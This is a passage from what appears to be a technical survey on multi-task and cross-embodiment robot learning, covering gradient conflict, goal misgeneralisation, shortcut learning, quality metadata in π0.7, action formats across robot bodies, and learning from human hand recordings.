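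*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) shows that training an FB model on data from many environments fails because the model averages future visits over all of them. If a door is on the left in half the training mazes and on the right in the others, the resulting policy may suit neither.

Their Belief-FB adds an encoder that reads a short trajectory from the current environment and passes a summary of its dynamics to $F$. Rotation-FB also draws the training values of $z$ from a separate region for each kind of dynamics, so that policies for different environments interfere less. As a comparison, they gave another FB model a label for each training environment. The scores below are for dynamics absent from training:

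| Test environment | Plain FB | FB with environment labels | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, new layouts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Point mass, new mazes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Simulated ant, new wind directions | 250 | 50 | 550 | 640 |
| Object scene, lower friction | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The labelled model did very well in its training environments, scoring 0.95 in the object scene, but failed completely at lower friction. Unlike a trajectory, a label contains no information about how a new environment resembles the old ones. The friction test is the most demanding of the four because training covered values from 0.4 to 1.0 and the test used 0.1 to 0.3.

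Bobrin and colleagues call their methods zero-shot because they update no network at test time, but the encoder needs data from the target environment. In these tests the data came from random actions, which are harmless in a simulated maze but could easily topple a humanoid.

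## Training one policy on many tasks

Successor features let a robot reuse old experience when only the reward changes, if the right features are available. Multi-task learning doesn't need these features, but it depends on two other assumptions.

The tasks must share structure. For example, racking cups and loading plates both involve reaching and grasping. If tasks share little, they mostly compete for the same weights. The training data must also include variation in whatever will differ in the target environment. If every training kitchen keeps its cups to the left of the sink, the policy may learn to reach left without looking for cups.

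### Telling the network what to do

A counter with a cup and a plate on it does not show which one the owner wants in the rack. The network therefore gets a description of the task as an extra input. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s, z_i)$, where $z_i$ describes task $i$, and maximise its return averaged over the tasks:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t\Big]\Big].$$

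Here $p$ is the distribution of tasks and $r^i_t$ is the reward for task $i$ at step $t$. The tasks may have different rewards, dynamics and starting states, but they share the same sets of states and actions. Meta-World, the benchmark that McLean and colleagues revised, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing the button on a coffee machine. In every task, the policy observes 39 numbers and outputs four, which control the hand and gripper.

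The simplest description of a task is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the task's position and 0 everywhere else. It identifies the task but contains no information about how tasks relate, and a new task has no position in the list. A learned embedding is a short vector for each task that training adjusts along with the network's weights, so similar tasks can end up with similar vectors. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, found that embeddings trained this way grouped tasks by robot body, although nobody had labelled the bodies.

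Another common design shares most layers and gives each task its own output layer, or head. On nine simulated humanoid tasks, embeddings did better than separate heads at every network size Nauman and colleagues tried. A head can only combine the shared features linearly, while an embedding enters at the input and can affect every layer.

Embeddings also let a policy adapt to new tasks with little data and without retraining the network. Nauman and colleagues trained a simulated hand to manipulate 85 objects, then froze the network and gave the hand 29 new ones. For each new object, they used 300 recorded transitions to pick the old embedding that worked best. The hand succeeded in over 90% of trials. The new objects required the same kind of movement as the old ones, so this is a favourable case.

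Robots that take requests from people are usually given the task as a sentence instead. A pre-trained text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, so a user can ask for something that isn't on a fixed list of tasks. The policy may still ignore the sentence, as the arm that kept picking up the green mug did.

### How much each task counts

Training on many tasks minimises a weighted sum of their losses, $\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$. Engineers often set the weights through sampling, because filling a share $w_i$ of each batch with data from task $i$ has the same effect on average. Suppose a robot has 9,000 recordings of cups and 1,000 of drawers. If every recording is equally likely to enter a batch, drawers make up 10% of it. If each task instead gets half the batch, the policy trains on each drawer recording nine times as often as on each cup recording, and may start to memorise the drawer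 recordings.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) give every task an equal share of the training data, which is natural when a simulator can supply as much as needed. Fixed recordings are harder to balance. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) combined about 545 hours of data from the Toyota Research Institute with 1,150 hours from elsewhere, and chose weights by experiment so that each batch included all the datasets.

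In reinforcement learning, tasks with larger rewards can dominate training even when every task is sampled equally often. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q$ of each action, alongside the actor, which chooses actions. The critic is usually trained to minimize the squared error $(Q - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target value. The derivative of this loss with respect to $Q$ is $2(Q-y)$, so larger errors produce larger updates. In the original version of Meta-World, the reward for moving an object to its goal reached about 1,200 per step. If another task's reward is at most 10 per step, its errors can be over a hundred times smaller, and it has little influence on the shared weights.

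### When two tasks pull the weights apart

Two tasks can also require conflicting updates to the policy. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in parameter space that most improve performance on the first and second task. If their dot product is negative, a step along either one worsens performance on the other task. Researchers call this a gradient conflict.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed a correction called PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). It computes a gradient for each task, checks each pair, and removes from a conflicting gradient the part that points against the other:

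$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1.$$

Geometrically, this projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other. Take $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-1$, so they conflict. The squared lengths are 1 for $g_1$ and 2 for $g_2$, which gives

$$g_1' = (1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad g_2' = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,\ 1).$$

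For a small step $d$, the improvement on task $i$ is roughly $g_i \cdot d$. Without the correction, the step is $g_1 + g_2 = (0, 1)$, which improves task 2 by 1 but doesn't improve task 1. The correction changes the step to $(0.5, 1.5)$, which still improves task 2 by 1 and also improves task 1 by 0.5.

The correction matters far more when one task has much larger rewards. If $g_2$ is a hundred times longer, $(-100, 100)$, the plain sum is $(-99, 100)$, which sets task 1 back by 99. After projection the sum is $(0.5, 100.5)$, and task 1 again improves by 0.5. So PCGrad also keeps tasks with large rewards from undoing progress on tasks with small ones, and some of its benefit should disappear when all tasks have rewards of similar size.

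### Even rewards and larger networks

*Meta-World+* provides a partial test of that prediction, because the benchmark's maintainers had replaced its reward functions. The scale of the old rewards varied widely between tasks, while the new ones run from 0 to 10 in every task. Many papers had compared scores across the two versions without noticing the change. McLean and colleagues ran several methods on both versions, with ten training runs each. The table gives success rates for three designs that try to control how tasks share a network. Soft modularisation learns a route through shared modules for each task, PaCo builds each task's weights from a shared set, and MOORE combines the outputs of several expert networks.

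| Method | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

With the old rewards, the best and worst of these designs are 45 points apart on 10 tasks and 43 points apart on 50, but with the new rewards they are only 11 and 7 points apart. Much of the apparent advantage of some ways of sharing a network came from their tolerance of uneven rewards.

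PCGrad fits the same pattern. It was one of the two best methods on 10 tasks with either set of rewards, but on 50 tasks its lead was much smaller with the new rewards. The new rewards' designers also tuned them until PPO could solve most tasks one at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. McLean and colleagues also failed to reproduce PCGrad's published success rates of 90% on 10 tasks and 70% on 50. They got 70.5% and 45.8%, probably because the original results came from an early version of the benchmark that no longer exists.

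Network size accounts for more of the supposed gains. In their scaling study, McLean and colleagues widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had as many parameters as each special design, and it matched or beat all of them. The extra width mattered mainly in the critic. With a critic 1,024 units wide, they could shrink the actor to 200 units with almost no loss in performance, but shrinking the critic while keeping a large actor reduced performance a lot. This makes sense because the critic has to represent the values of every action in every task.

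The study did not test PCGrad, but it cites a 2022 paper by Kurin and colleagues in which gradient projection did not significantly beat plain training with good regularisation. The study also left out some training tricks that the original versions of soft modularisation and PaCo used, so it compares only the architectures.

Nauman and colleagues come closest to answering whether large networks need gradient correction. Their method, BRC, uses a large critic with normalisation layers, learned task embeddings and a different loss. They divide each task's rewards by the highest return the policy has achieved on it so far. The critic then treats value estimation as classification. It splits the range of possible returns into bins and outputs a probability $q_k$ for each bin $k$, and the loss is the cross-entropy with the target probabilities $p_k$:

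$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_k} = q_k - p_k,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the network's raw output for bin $k$. The derivative always lies between $-1$ and 1, however large the error in the value. A task with huge rewards can no longer drown out the others.

On the nine humanoid tasks, gradients conflicted less often as the network grew. BRC also outperformed PCGrad, PaCo and other multi-task methods. Nauman and colleagues trained every combination of BRC's three components and averaged each one's contribution over the combinations. The larger critic accounted for about 62% of the improvement. Training an ordinary small network on all the tasks gave worse average performance than training on each task alone.

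These results suggest that gradient correction mainly helps with small networks and uneven rewards. PCGrad also adds computation because it needs a separate gradient for every task. But the PCGrad scores in this comparison came from earlier papers or from official code with its own smaller networks, so they don't show how much projection would help a network like BRC's, which may still have some gradient conflicts.

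Training on more tasks helped once the network was large enough. On a single task, performance stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while on many tasks it was still rising beyond 250 million. When Nauman and colleagues trained a policy on six and then nine humanoid tasks instead of three, it improved on the three tasks common to all the runs and learned three new tasks better. McLean and colleagues found that their largest networks had many dormant neurons when trained on 10 tasks but almost none when trained on 50. Dormant neurons hardly respond to any input, and having many of them suggests that a network is less able to learn.

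Such benefits are easy to see in Meta-World because its tasks are short and similar, the policy gets an informative reward at every step, and it is given object positions instead of having to find them in an image.

### The coin at the end of the level

A policy that does well on all its training tasks may still have learned something other than what its designers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a large set of computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the character often jumped past it and continued to the end of the level.

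In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. In one video game, the character still avoided monsters and cleared gaps while pursuing the wrong goal. This differs from the failure of a robot arm that fumbles a slippery cup because it has never handled one. It can also do more harm, since a competent policy gets further with the wrong goal.

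The training levels varied widely in layout, obstacles and background, which is why the jumping carried over. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every level, so adding more levels of this kind could not have distinguished the two goals. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Even a few percent made the policy much more likely to go for the coin, because running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward in those levels.

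Varied training data removes a wrong rule only if the rule fails on some of that data. For a kitchen robot, a few recordings with cups in unusual places may help more than thousands from other kitchens where the cups are beside the sink. Someone has to think of the factor that needs to vary. Variety also doesn't help when the right action depends on information the policy never receives, such as which way up the owner wants the cups.

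### Reading the task from the camera angle

A policy trained on robot data pooled from many laboratories can learn to ignore its instructions. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has over a million recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, tables and tasks. The image alone often reveals which laboratory a recording came from, and therefore which tasks are likely.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, an instruction from one part of the collection. All three instead went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in another part. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning that a policy relies on features that are irrelevant to the task but happen to predict the right action in the training data.

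They model the problem with two quantities. Let $u$ be what should determine the action, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Within each of two equally large sub-datasets, $u$ and $v$ vary independently, but the sub-datasets have no objects and no camera angles in common. The shortcut's strength is the mutual information $I(u,v)$, the number of bits that the camera angle reveals about the object, scaled by the entropies $H$, which measure how much each quantity varies:

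$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$C$ is the total entropy of $u$ and $v$ within the two sub-datasets. With one object and one camera angle in each, $C = 0$ and the ratio is 1, so the camera angle fully determines the object. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the ratio falls to one third.

The ratio overstates the effect of this kind of variety. The mutual information is still exactly 1 bit, because the camera angle still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from. Extra variety inside each sub-dataset only makes that bit less useful for choosing the action. Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the mutual information, because the camera angle gives no information about the object if both contain the same objects in the same proportions.

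Xing and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm. In the training data, they always paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. At test time they swapped the pairing. When the angles varied little within each range and the two ranges were far apart, policies performed the task that had been paired with the camera angle and never succeeded at the task they were instructed to do. Varying the angles more within each range, or moving the ranges closer together, weakened this shortcut. This held even for π0, a VLA model with extensive robot pre-training. Adding object positions did not help a policy without language input, probably because nothing in its input indicated that the object was what mattered.

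In another test, more variety made the policy worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. When the angles were swapped between tasks, success dropped to zero because each angle now identified a single task.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a physical arm, with one object always filmed from one camera and another object from a second. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75%, and the policy stopped performing the wrong task. The new recordings made the camera view less predictive of the instruction, though they didn't show how to handle the first two objects from the swapped cameras. Without any new recordings, generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera raised success from 20% to 55%.

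The physical test involved only three objects, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a large dataset, but the method is easy enough to try anyway. A team that adds data from a new kitchen could record some old tasks there and some new tasks in the old kitchen.

### Toyota's blind trials

Most comparisons of robot policies use few trials, run by evaluators who know which one is running. The Toyota team ran about 1,800 physical trials in which the evaluators did not know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement of objects, every policy made one attempt, in random order. Between attempts, the evaluator reset the scene to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition on physical robots, and usually 200 in simulation.

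The multi-task policy had trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of Toyota's own tasks. The team tested it both directly and after fine-tuning on a single task. The baseline had the same architecture but trained on that task alone. The shifted conditions in simulation changed the lighting, textures and cameras. The table counts simulated tasks, out of 16 that were part of the pre-training, on which the multi-task policy was reliably better or worse than the baseline:

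| Policy | Normal conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, then fine-tuned | 3 better, 1 worse | 10 better, 1 worse |
| Multi-task without fine-tuning | 3 better, 4 worse | 4 better, 2 worse |

Multi-task training helped mostly under distribution shift, and mostly after fine-tuning. The gap in average success between the fine-tuned policy and the baseline widened under shift. In eight comparisons on physical robots, the policy without fine-tuning was never reliably better than the baseline, and it was worse in three of them. A team that needs a policy for only one task in an unchanging environment might therefore gain little from training on 500 other tasks.

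One case meets the definition of negative transfer. The fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down under normal conditions in 33.5% of trials, well below the baseline. In 89 of 200 trials, the arm never left its starting pose. The team's statistics account for random variation in testing a network but not in training it, so a policy from another training run might not have frozen like this.

Multi-task training also reduced the need for new data. The team designed long tasks absent from the pre-training data, such as coring and slicing an apple. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy matched the baseline with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a physical task, setting a breakfast table, it outperformed the baseline with 15% of them. When there was little data for the new task, performance rose steadily with the amount of pre-training data, including data from other laboratories' robots,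 but this amount mattered less when data for the new task was plentiful. Success rates on the long tasks were often low, so much of this evidence comes from counting completed steps.

After the trials, the team found that a bug had scaled some pre-training recordings with another dataset's settings. A smaller simulated test with the bug fixed gave similar results under normal conditions and better results when conditions shifted, so the main trials may understate the benefit.

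Removing the motionless frames at the start of demonstrations helped single-task policies in simulation. But to the team's surprise, the multi-task policy then more often carried out tasks it had not been asked to do, so the team went back to pre-training on the uncut recordings.

### Labelling how well the robot did

A larger pool of recordings also contains more bad ones. Some operators are slow, others drop things, and recordings of a policy's own attempts include failures. Most teams filter these out. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) keeps them and gives the policy information about how good each one is.

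Without such labels, a cloned policy learns the average behaviour in its data. If $\ell$ is the instruction and $m$ describes the manner of an attempt, the policy fits the mixture

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \sum_m p(m \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, \ell, m).$$

Suppose 30% of the recordings of shirt folding are careful and 70% are sloppy. A policy that gets only the instruction learns to fold sloppily most of the time. If it also gets $m$ during training, it can learn the two ways of folding separately, and a user can ask for the careful one.

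π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about five billion parameters. A four-billion-parameter vision-language model processes up to four camera views, each with up to six frames of history. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads the larger one's internal features and outputs the next 50 actions. Gradients from the action expert do not flow back into the vision-language model, which trains on a simplified text-like version of the actions instead. The designers chose this for its more stable loss.

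The prompt can contain several things besides the instruction:

- the current step of the task, such as "pick up the peeler"
- images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model produces when the robot is running
- metadata, consisting of the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake
- whether the actions control the joints or the position of the hand.

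During training, most of these parts are missing at random from some examples. Only a quarter of the examples include goal images, and 15% have no metadata at all, so the policy also works with an incomplete prompt. When the robot is running, the team always asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the training data for that task.

To test the metadata, Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without them and another without recordings of earlier policies. Both did worse than the full model at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, especially in successes per hour. The recordings included attempts by specialist policies that the company had trained with reinforcement learning on single tasks, so some of the full model's skill came from single-task training. The full model roughly matched those specialists without any fine-tuning and was faster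 at building boxes and at the harder laundry.

In a more controlled experiment, limited to folding T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without metadata. The policy kept improving with more data when it had metadata, even though the average quality of the data fell, but the extra data could make it worse when it didn't. This is good evidence that metadata can make otherwise harmful demonstrations useful, though it comes from one task.

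They also tested the value of varied tasks while holding the amount of data fixed. They trained one model without the 20% of the data with the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that the team had never deliberately recorded, such as wiping headphones or scooping rice into a cooker, removing the varied data reduced performance far more than removing random data. Variety may not be the only reason, because the most varied 20% probably also contained the tasks most similar to the test tasks, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

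π0.7 also did better than its predecessors when the instruction contradicted the habits in its data. In training, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Told to do the opposite, the new model managed it much more often than the older ones. Another test asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data showed only the reverse. There the instruction was not enough, and the policy needed the generated goal images to succeed. Those images show the food already on its way to the fridge, which leaves much less room for the old habit.

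Success rates are often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. Ai and colleagues caution that they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because the training data is so large that it may include a similar movement under a different label.

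## Sharing data between different robot bodies

Unlike multi-task training on one robot, pooling data from many robots means combining lists of joint commands that differ in length, and the third number in each list may move joints in quite different places. Researchers have to decide what the numbers mean before one network can learn from all the robots. They pool data despite this extra work because collecting demonstrations on every new robot is slow and expensive.

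### Fitting unlike robots into one model

Robot actions commonly specify how the gripper moves rather than how each joint moves. An end-effector action uses six numbers per arm for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus one for opening or closing it. An action such as "two centimetres left, then close" makes sense for any arm with a gripper, and software on each robot works out the joint angles.

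The alternative is to keep joint commands and pad them to a fixed length. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) uses a vector with 200 slots, each reserved for one kind of part, such as a joint of the right arm. A single arm with a dexterous hand fills 13 slots, a two-armed humanoid upper body fills 26, and a similar robot with a moving head and waist fills 31. The remaining slots stay at zero. Robots share data through the slots for the parts they have in common.

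The network may also need to know which body it controls. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a description of the body, including its size, mass and link lengths. Unlike a one-hot label, this description carries information about how robots resemble each other. The network treats the joints as a set of any size, so the same weights can control robots with different numbers of legs.

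Other designs share a large central network and give each robot its own small input and output networks. Zhi, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOTIF* that these robot-specific networks are too small to align very different bodies, and that the design relies on large-scale pre-training instead of an explicit alignment mechanism.

*MOTIF* learns a shared vocabulary of movements. It cuts recorded end-effector paths into short segments, shifts and rotates each one to a common starting pose, and scales it by the robot's workspace. An encoder compresses a segment into a few vectors $z_m$ and replaces each with the nearest entry $c_j$ in a learned codebook:

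$$k_m = \arg\min_j \lVert z_m - c_j \rVert .$$

Two further losses make the entries independent of the robot. One trains the encoder to give similar encodings to segments that come from the same instruction and a similar stage of the task. The other trains a classifier to identify the robot from $z_m$, while training the encoder to prevent this. A predictor then chooses codebook entries from the camera image and the instruction, and a final network turns them into commands for the particular robot. Zhi and colleagues report gains of 6.5% in simulation and 43.7% on physical robots over strong baselines when there are few demonstrations on the target robot.

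All these formats assume that both bodies can carry out the same intended motion, or at least reach the same outcome. This is also true of the learned vocabulary of *MOTIF*, since it starts from end-effector paths. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) point out in the position paper *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that specifying the hand's motion is not enough for tasks that need whole-body coordination or a particular dynamic response. One robot may unfold a garment by shaking it, while another is too slow to do this and has to unfold it step by step. Translating the first robot's hand motion will not help the second, which needs a different strategy. It can learn that strategy only if the model represents the goal separately from the motion.

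### The same command moves two robots differently

Even when two robots use the same action format, the same action can move them differently. Most policies learn to output the command sent to the robot's low-level controller, and arms often move less than commanded. Suppose a 10 mm command moves one arm 8 mm and another 5 mm. A policy trained on the first arm outputs 10 mm to produce an 8 mm movement, so the second arm stops 3 mm short.

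Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, train the policy on the motion that the hand actually made, which any robot's recordings contain as long as they include the hand's pose. A small linear model then converts the desired displacement $\Delta p$ into a command for the robot at hand:

$$\hat{u} = W\,\Delta p + b.$$

To fit $W$ and $b$, a script moves the robot at random for about a minute. For the second arm in the example, $W$ would be 2 and an 8 mm motion would need a 16 mm command. While the policy runs, the model keeps correcting itself from the motion it observes:

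$$e = W\,\Delta p_{\text{obs}} + b - \hat{u}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \mu\, e\,\Delta p_{\text{obs}}^{\top}, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \mu\, e.$$

If the arm has picked up something heavy and the 16 mm command moves it only 4 mm, then $e = 8 - 16 = -8$ mm. With the learning rate $\mu = 0.2$ that Lee and colleagues used, $b$ rises by 1.6 mm, and the next command is larger.

In one test of SPACE, policies learned to sweep a cloth from demonstrations on a UR5 arm and then ran on a Franka arm. A policy trained to predict commands fell short of its targets and never succeeded. SPACE, which predicts motion instead, succeeded in 92% of trials. Sending the predicted motion straight to the controller, without the linear model, also gave 0% success, so the method needs both the motion predictions and the linear model.

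Another test used two Franka arms of the same model, built in 2022 and 2024, with the same controller and settings. A command policy succeeded in 98% of trials on the arm that supplied its demonstrations, but only 18% on the other. SPACE succeeded in 84% of trials on that second arm. Some of the apparent difference between robot bodies may therefore come from how their motors and controllers respond, which is much easier to correct. A policy with memory could also infer that response from recent history.

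These results do not show that end-effector actions work better than joint actions. Ai and colleagues compared the two on predecessors of π0.7, across several pairs of robots, and found no clear advantage for either. But they compared two kinds of command, whereas Lee and colleagues compared commands with achieved motion.

Recording achieved motion also makes it possible to use data that contain no robot commands, such as recordings from a hand-held gripper that tracks its own movement while a person does the task. Lee and colleagues combined 550 such recordings of someone putting a marker in a bowl with only 10 Franka demonstrations. Using achieved motion for both sources raised success by 50 percentage points over using commands for the robot demonstrations. The test was small, with eight marker positions and one bowl position, and success fell to 5% for both policies when the robot carried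 out all 16 predicted actions before looking again, instead of the first four.

Displacement also leaves out force. A hand pressing a sponge against a plate may barely move whether it presses gently or hard, so SPACE cannot distinguish the two from the recorded path.

### Learning from human hands

People who collect data with a hand-held gripper use the same kind of tool as the robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded people using their hands instead, and treated them as one more embodiment. The volunteers wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the camera's path and 17 points on each hand, and the researchers defined an "end effector" from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. They could not reliably estimate how far a hand was open, so the policy learned to operate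 the gripper from robot data alone.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human data and robot data from the most similar task. In each case the human data showed something that the robot data lacked:

| Task | Shown only by people | Human data | Robot data alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
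| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the share of items that ended up in the right place. Kareer and colleagues say that adding human data nearly doubled the overall score, which fits the two tidying tasks but not the other two. The egg result is the most interesting because the robot learned the sorting rule entirely from human data. Without that data, it could pack eggs but chose between the cartons more or less at random, so 57% is close to chance.

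The human recordings taught the robot both what to do next and how to move. In the two tidying tasks, one part of the model names the next step and another produces the motion. Training both parts on human data worked best. When only the first part was trained on human data, the robot carried out the named steps incorrectly. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, it took one that was already on the tray. When only the second part was trained on human data, the model kept naming the same step after the robot had finished it.

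How much a policy gains from human data depends on its pre-training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the target robots, and with one also pre-trained on data from many other robots. Human data did not help the models at 0% and 25%. On the dresser task, it brought no gain up to 50% and possibly caused some negative transfer. Clear benefits appeared at 75% and above, and were largest when pre-training also included other robots. More robot pre-training alone did not enable the robot to sort eggs.

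Their explanation is that varied pre-training leads the network to represent a human hand and a gripper in similar ways. In plots of the network's internal features, human and robot data formed separate clusters without pre-training and overlapped more as pre-training became more diverse. This evidence is suggestive, but the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, and the models with more varied pre-training had presumably also seen more data. The experiment doesn't establish that the overlap causes the transfer.

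On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a comparable amount of data from the target robot. They worked less well for clearing the table. The paper reports 25% with human data against 65% with robot data, which is hard to reconcile with its main result of 63% with human data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On the same task, about seven and a half hours of demonstrations from a UR5, a different arm from the target, also helped, but less than data from the target robot. Human data seem to work much like data from another unfamiliar robot, at least when people repeat a task on request and keep their hands in view of the camera, which produces cleaner data than video of ordinary life would.

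### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar arm

In the human study, the target robot had been trained on a related task. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry on a robot for which it had training data only from other tasks. Most of their laundry data came from a light, two-armed robot. The target was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, sit at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and are harder to operate precisely by remote control.

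With generated goal images, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of trials and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the lighter robot but never with the UR5e, made three attempts each without practice. They succeeded in 80.6% of trials and completed 90.9% of the task.

The match is impressive, but it compares first attempts, and the operators would probably improve after an hour on the UR5e. With only 30 human trials, the standard error on the operators' success rate is also about seven percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference.

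π0.7 did not simply copy the motion. Human operators of the lighter robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 grasped vertically on the UR5e, which suits the position of those arms. In another task, putting a shirt in a bag, the source robot held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. A single UR5e arm, with its longer reach, picked the shirt up and placed it in the bag. The company describes these as strategies that the model discovered. It may also have learned how a UR5e usually grasps things from that robot's other tasks, which would still be useful transfer but a less mysterious kind.

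Older models could do some of this when the robot bodies were more similar. The company tested three generations, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7. After learning to set a table from several other types of robot, all three did it well on a robot whose own data did not include the task. When the only source was the larger UR5e pair and the target was the smaller robot, π0.5 did very poorly while π0.6 still did well. On the shirt-bagging task, which required transfer from two small arms to one large arm, π0.7 did far better than both older models.

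### When other robots' data do harm

The successes so far relied largely on good demonstrations or on quality labels for the bad ones. Abe and colleagues tested training with a large share of poor data. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards, without making new attempts. Their algorithm estimates the value of each recorded action, then imitates the actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

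The data came from 16 simulated walking robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. When all recordings came from expert policies, training on every robot together gave the same average return as training on each alone, 63.3 or 63.4. The researchers then took 70% of the data from the early, clumsy stage of each robot's training. The average fell only slightly when they pooled the robots, from 39.4 to 37.6, but this hid very large changes for individual robots. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a robot's gradient and those of the others, where a lower value means less agreement about how to change the network:

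| Robot | Legs | Return, trained alone | Return, trained together | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 | 0.102 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 | 0.118 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 0.070 |
| NAO | 2 | 91.6 | 86.4 | 0.107 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 0.097 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 | 0.088 |

Four of the nine quadrupeds gained more than 10 points, and all four had done badly on their own. Two of the six bipeds, the H1 and the G1, lost almost all of their score, a clear case of negative transfer.

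Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to gradient conflict. The share of robot pairs with opposing gradients rose with the amount of poor data and with the variety of bodies. Among robots whose return changed by more than 10 points, those with more similar gradients gained more, with a correlation of 0.815, but there were only six such robots. ANYmal B had the lowest gradient similarity of all 16 robots, yet its return did not fall, so conflict can't be the whole explanation. The bipeds also had fewer similar robots in the data to learn from.

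Abe and colleagues' remedy is to update the policy for one group of similar robots at a time. They represent each body as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, and group the robots by the distances between these graphs. On the forward-walking data, this raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0. Ordinary training with as many updates on smaller batches reached 44.2, so about half of the improvement came from the larger number of updates. The choice of groups also mattered, since random groups gave 38.7 and sorting the robots mainly by number of legs gave 34.5, which was worse than no grouping. PCGrad, the gradient correction from multi-task learning, helped much less than grouping by body.

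Data from other robots can still help when joint training on it hurts performance. In a separate experiment, Abe and colleagues pre-trained a network on 15 robots and then fine-tuned it on the one left out. The G1 learned faster this way than from scratch. Fine-tuning updates the weights using only the G1's data, whereas joint training keeps updating them for the other robots too.

### Giving less weight to unhelpful recordings

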